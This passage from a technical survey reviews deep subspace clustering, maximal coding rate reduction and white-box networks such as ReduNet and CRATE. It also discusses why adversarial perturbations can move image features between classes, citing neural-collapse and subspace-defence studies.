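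Forcing every image's features to have the same length prevents the collapse to the origin. But in the best solutions, each image's features need only match those of at least one other image, up to sign. The images can therefore form any number of groups from one to half the number of images, regardless of their real classes. Haeffele and colleagues trained such a network on 100 points from two parabolas, fixing only the total size of the features. Nearly all the features ended up close to the origin, as the theory predicts.

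They then repeated the original experiments. The 2017 method cleaned up its coefficients before clustering by removing small values and applying further transformations. Haeffele and colleagues applied the same clean-up to the raw images and to features from a plain autoencoder:

| Clustering accuracy | Raw images | Plain autoencoder | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B, with clean-up | 94.4% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
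| Extended Yale B, without | 68.7% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| COIL100 (objects), with clean-up | 66.5% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| COIL100, without | 47.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| ORL (faces), with clean-up | 78.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| ORL, without | 72.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |

Most of the published improvement came from the clean-up. The full method did not clearly beat the plain autoencoder in any of the six comparisons. Researchers still use the design. *A mini-batch training strategy for deep subspace clustering networks* (2025), for example, builds on a modified form of the layer that rebuilds features from one another.

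### Rate reduction and white-box networks

With labels, one can ask for separate subspaces more directly. Yu, Chan and colleagues, in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, proposed maximal coding rate reduction. The coding rate estimates how many bits per image it takes to store a set of features with a permitted error of ε:

**R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(mε²) × ZZᵀ)**

The columns of Z are the d-dimensional features of m images. Features that spread in many directions have a high rate. Training maximises the rate of the whole dataset minus the average rate of the classes, weighted by class size.

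Suppose that there are two equally large classes with two features per image, every feature vector has length one, and ε = 0.5. The rates for three arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Whole dataset | Average class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes on the same line | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Each class spread evenly over the plane | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Classes on perpendicular lines | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |

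The objective rewards perpendicular classes but not the collapse that Haeffele and colleagues found, because collapsing everything also lowers the first term. Perpendicular subspaces have a coherence of 0, which is ideal for the block-sparse recovery conditions.

*ReduNet* (2021) turns this objective into a network design. Each layer takes one step that increases the rate difference, so the training data determine the layers one after another. Its designers call the result a white-box network because every operation has a known purpose. Their robustness experiment tested wrong training labels rather than changed inputs. The features of correctly labelled images still became compact, while those of wrongly labelled images did not.

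Later versions adjust this design. *ESS-ReduNet* (2024) is designed to separate the classes' subspaces better, and *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) replaces the coding rate with an approximation that adapts to the current features. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) extends the approach to transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models. Its network, CRATE, performs well on ImageNet, though it wasn't designed to match the best engineered transformers.

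Whether CRATE's layers do what the theory intends is less settled. A longer paper with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), checks the objective at each layer and reports that the layers work as designed. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* treats both this and whether the objective causes good performance on new data as open questions. Ma, who worked on several of these networks, still presented them as a general framework in an October 2025 tutorial, *Learning Deep Low-Dimensional Models from High-Dimensional Data*. Published tests of CRATE under adversarial attack are hard to find.

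Using such features in SBSC would create a further problem, because the method relies on the attacked input being the clean signal plus a perturbation. A nonlinear network doesn't preserve this sum, so the same perturbation can change the features of two images in different ways. One could fill an attack dictionary with the changes observed in the features of training images, but there would be no reason to expect the change for a new image to be a combination of them unless the network is nearly linear around all these images.

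### Why a small change in the input can move the features far

Rate reduction controls where the features of training images end up, but not how quickly the features change between those images. Separating classes well can force the features to change quickly. Suppose photographs of two people, treated as vectors of length one, are 10 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 0.17. If the network maps them to perpendicular vectors of length one, their features are 1.41 apart. The network must therefore stretch the path between them at least eightfold on average. It can stretch some directions much more, because the effects of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch a direction by a factor of 1.5 together stretch it by a factor of 58.

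Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, observed the consequences in ordinary networks. Late in training, the features of each class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes form a regular, widely spaced arrangement called a simplex. This is an extreme case of giving each class its own low-dimensional piece. Yet small attacks destroyed the arrangement, and the features of attacked images jumped from one class's point to another's. Such an image would fit the wrong class almost perfectly, with a small residual, so a block-sparse solver could represent it without an attack block.

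Projecting the features back onto the right subspace can't undo a jump from one class to another. *Subspace Defense* (2024) projected attacked features onto the main directions of clean features, which made the classifier more robust but didn't completely remove the effect of the attacks. A projection removes only the part of the change that points out of the clean subspace, and a jump between classes can stay largely inside it.

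Adversarial training targets the steepness directly. In networks trained to withstand attacks, Su and colleagues found that clean and attacked images formed matching arrangements, and that assigning each image to the nearest class point gave a robust classifier. They also found that early layers still arranged attacked images reliably while later layers did not, so it may be better to fit subspaces to features from early layers.
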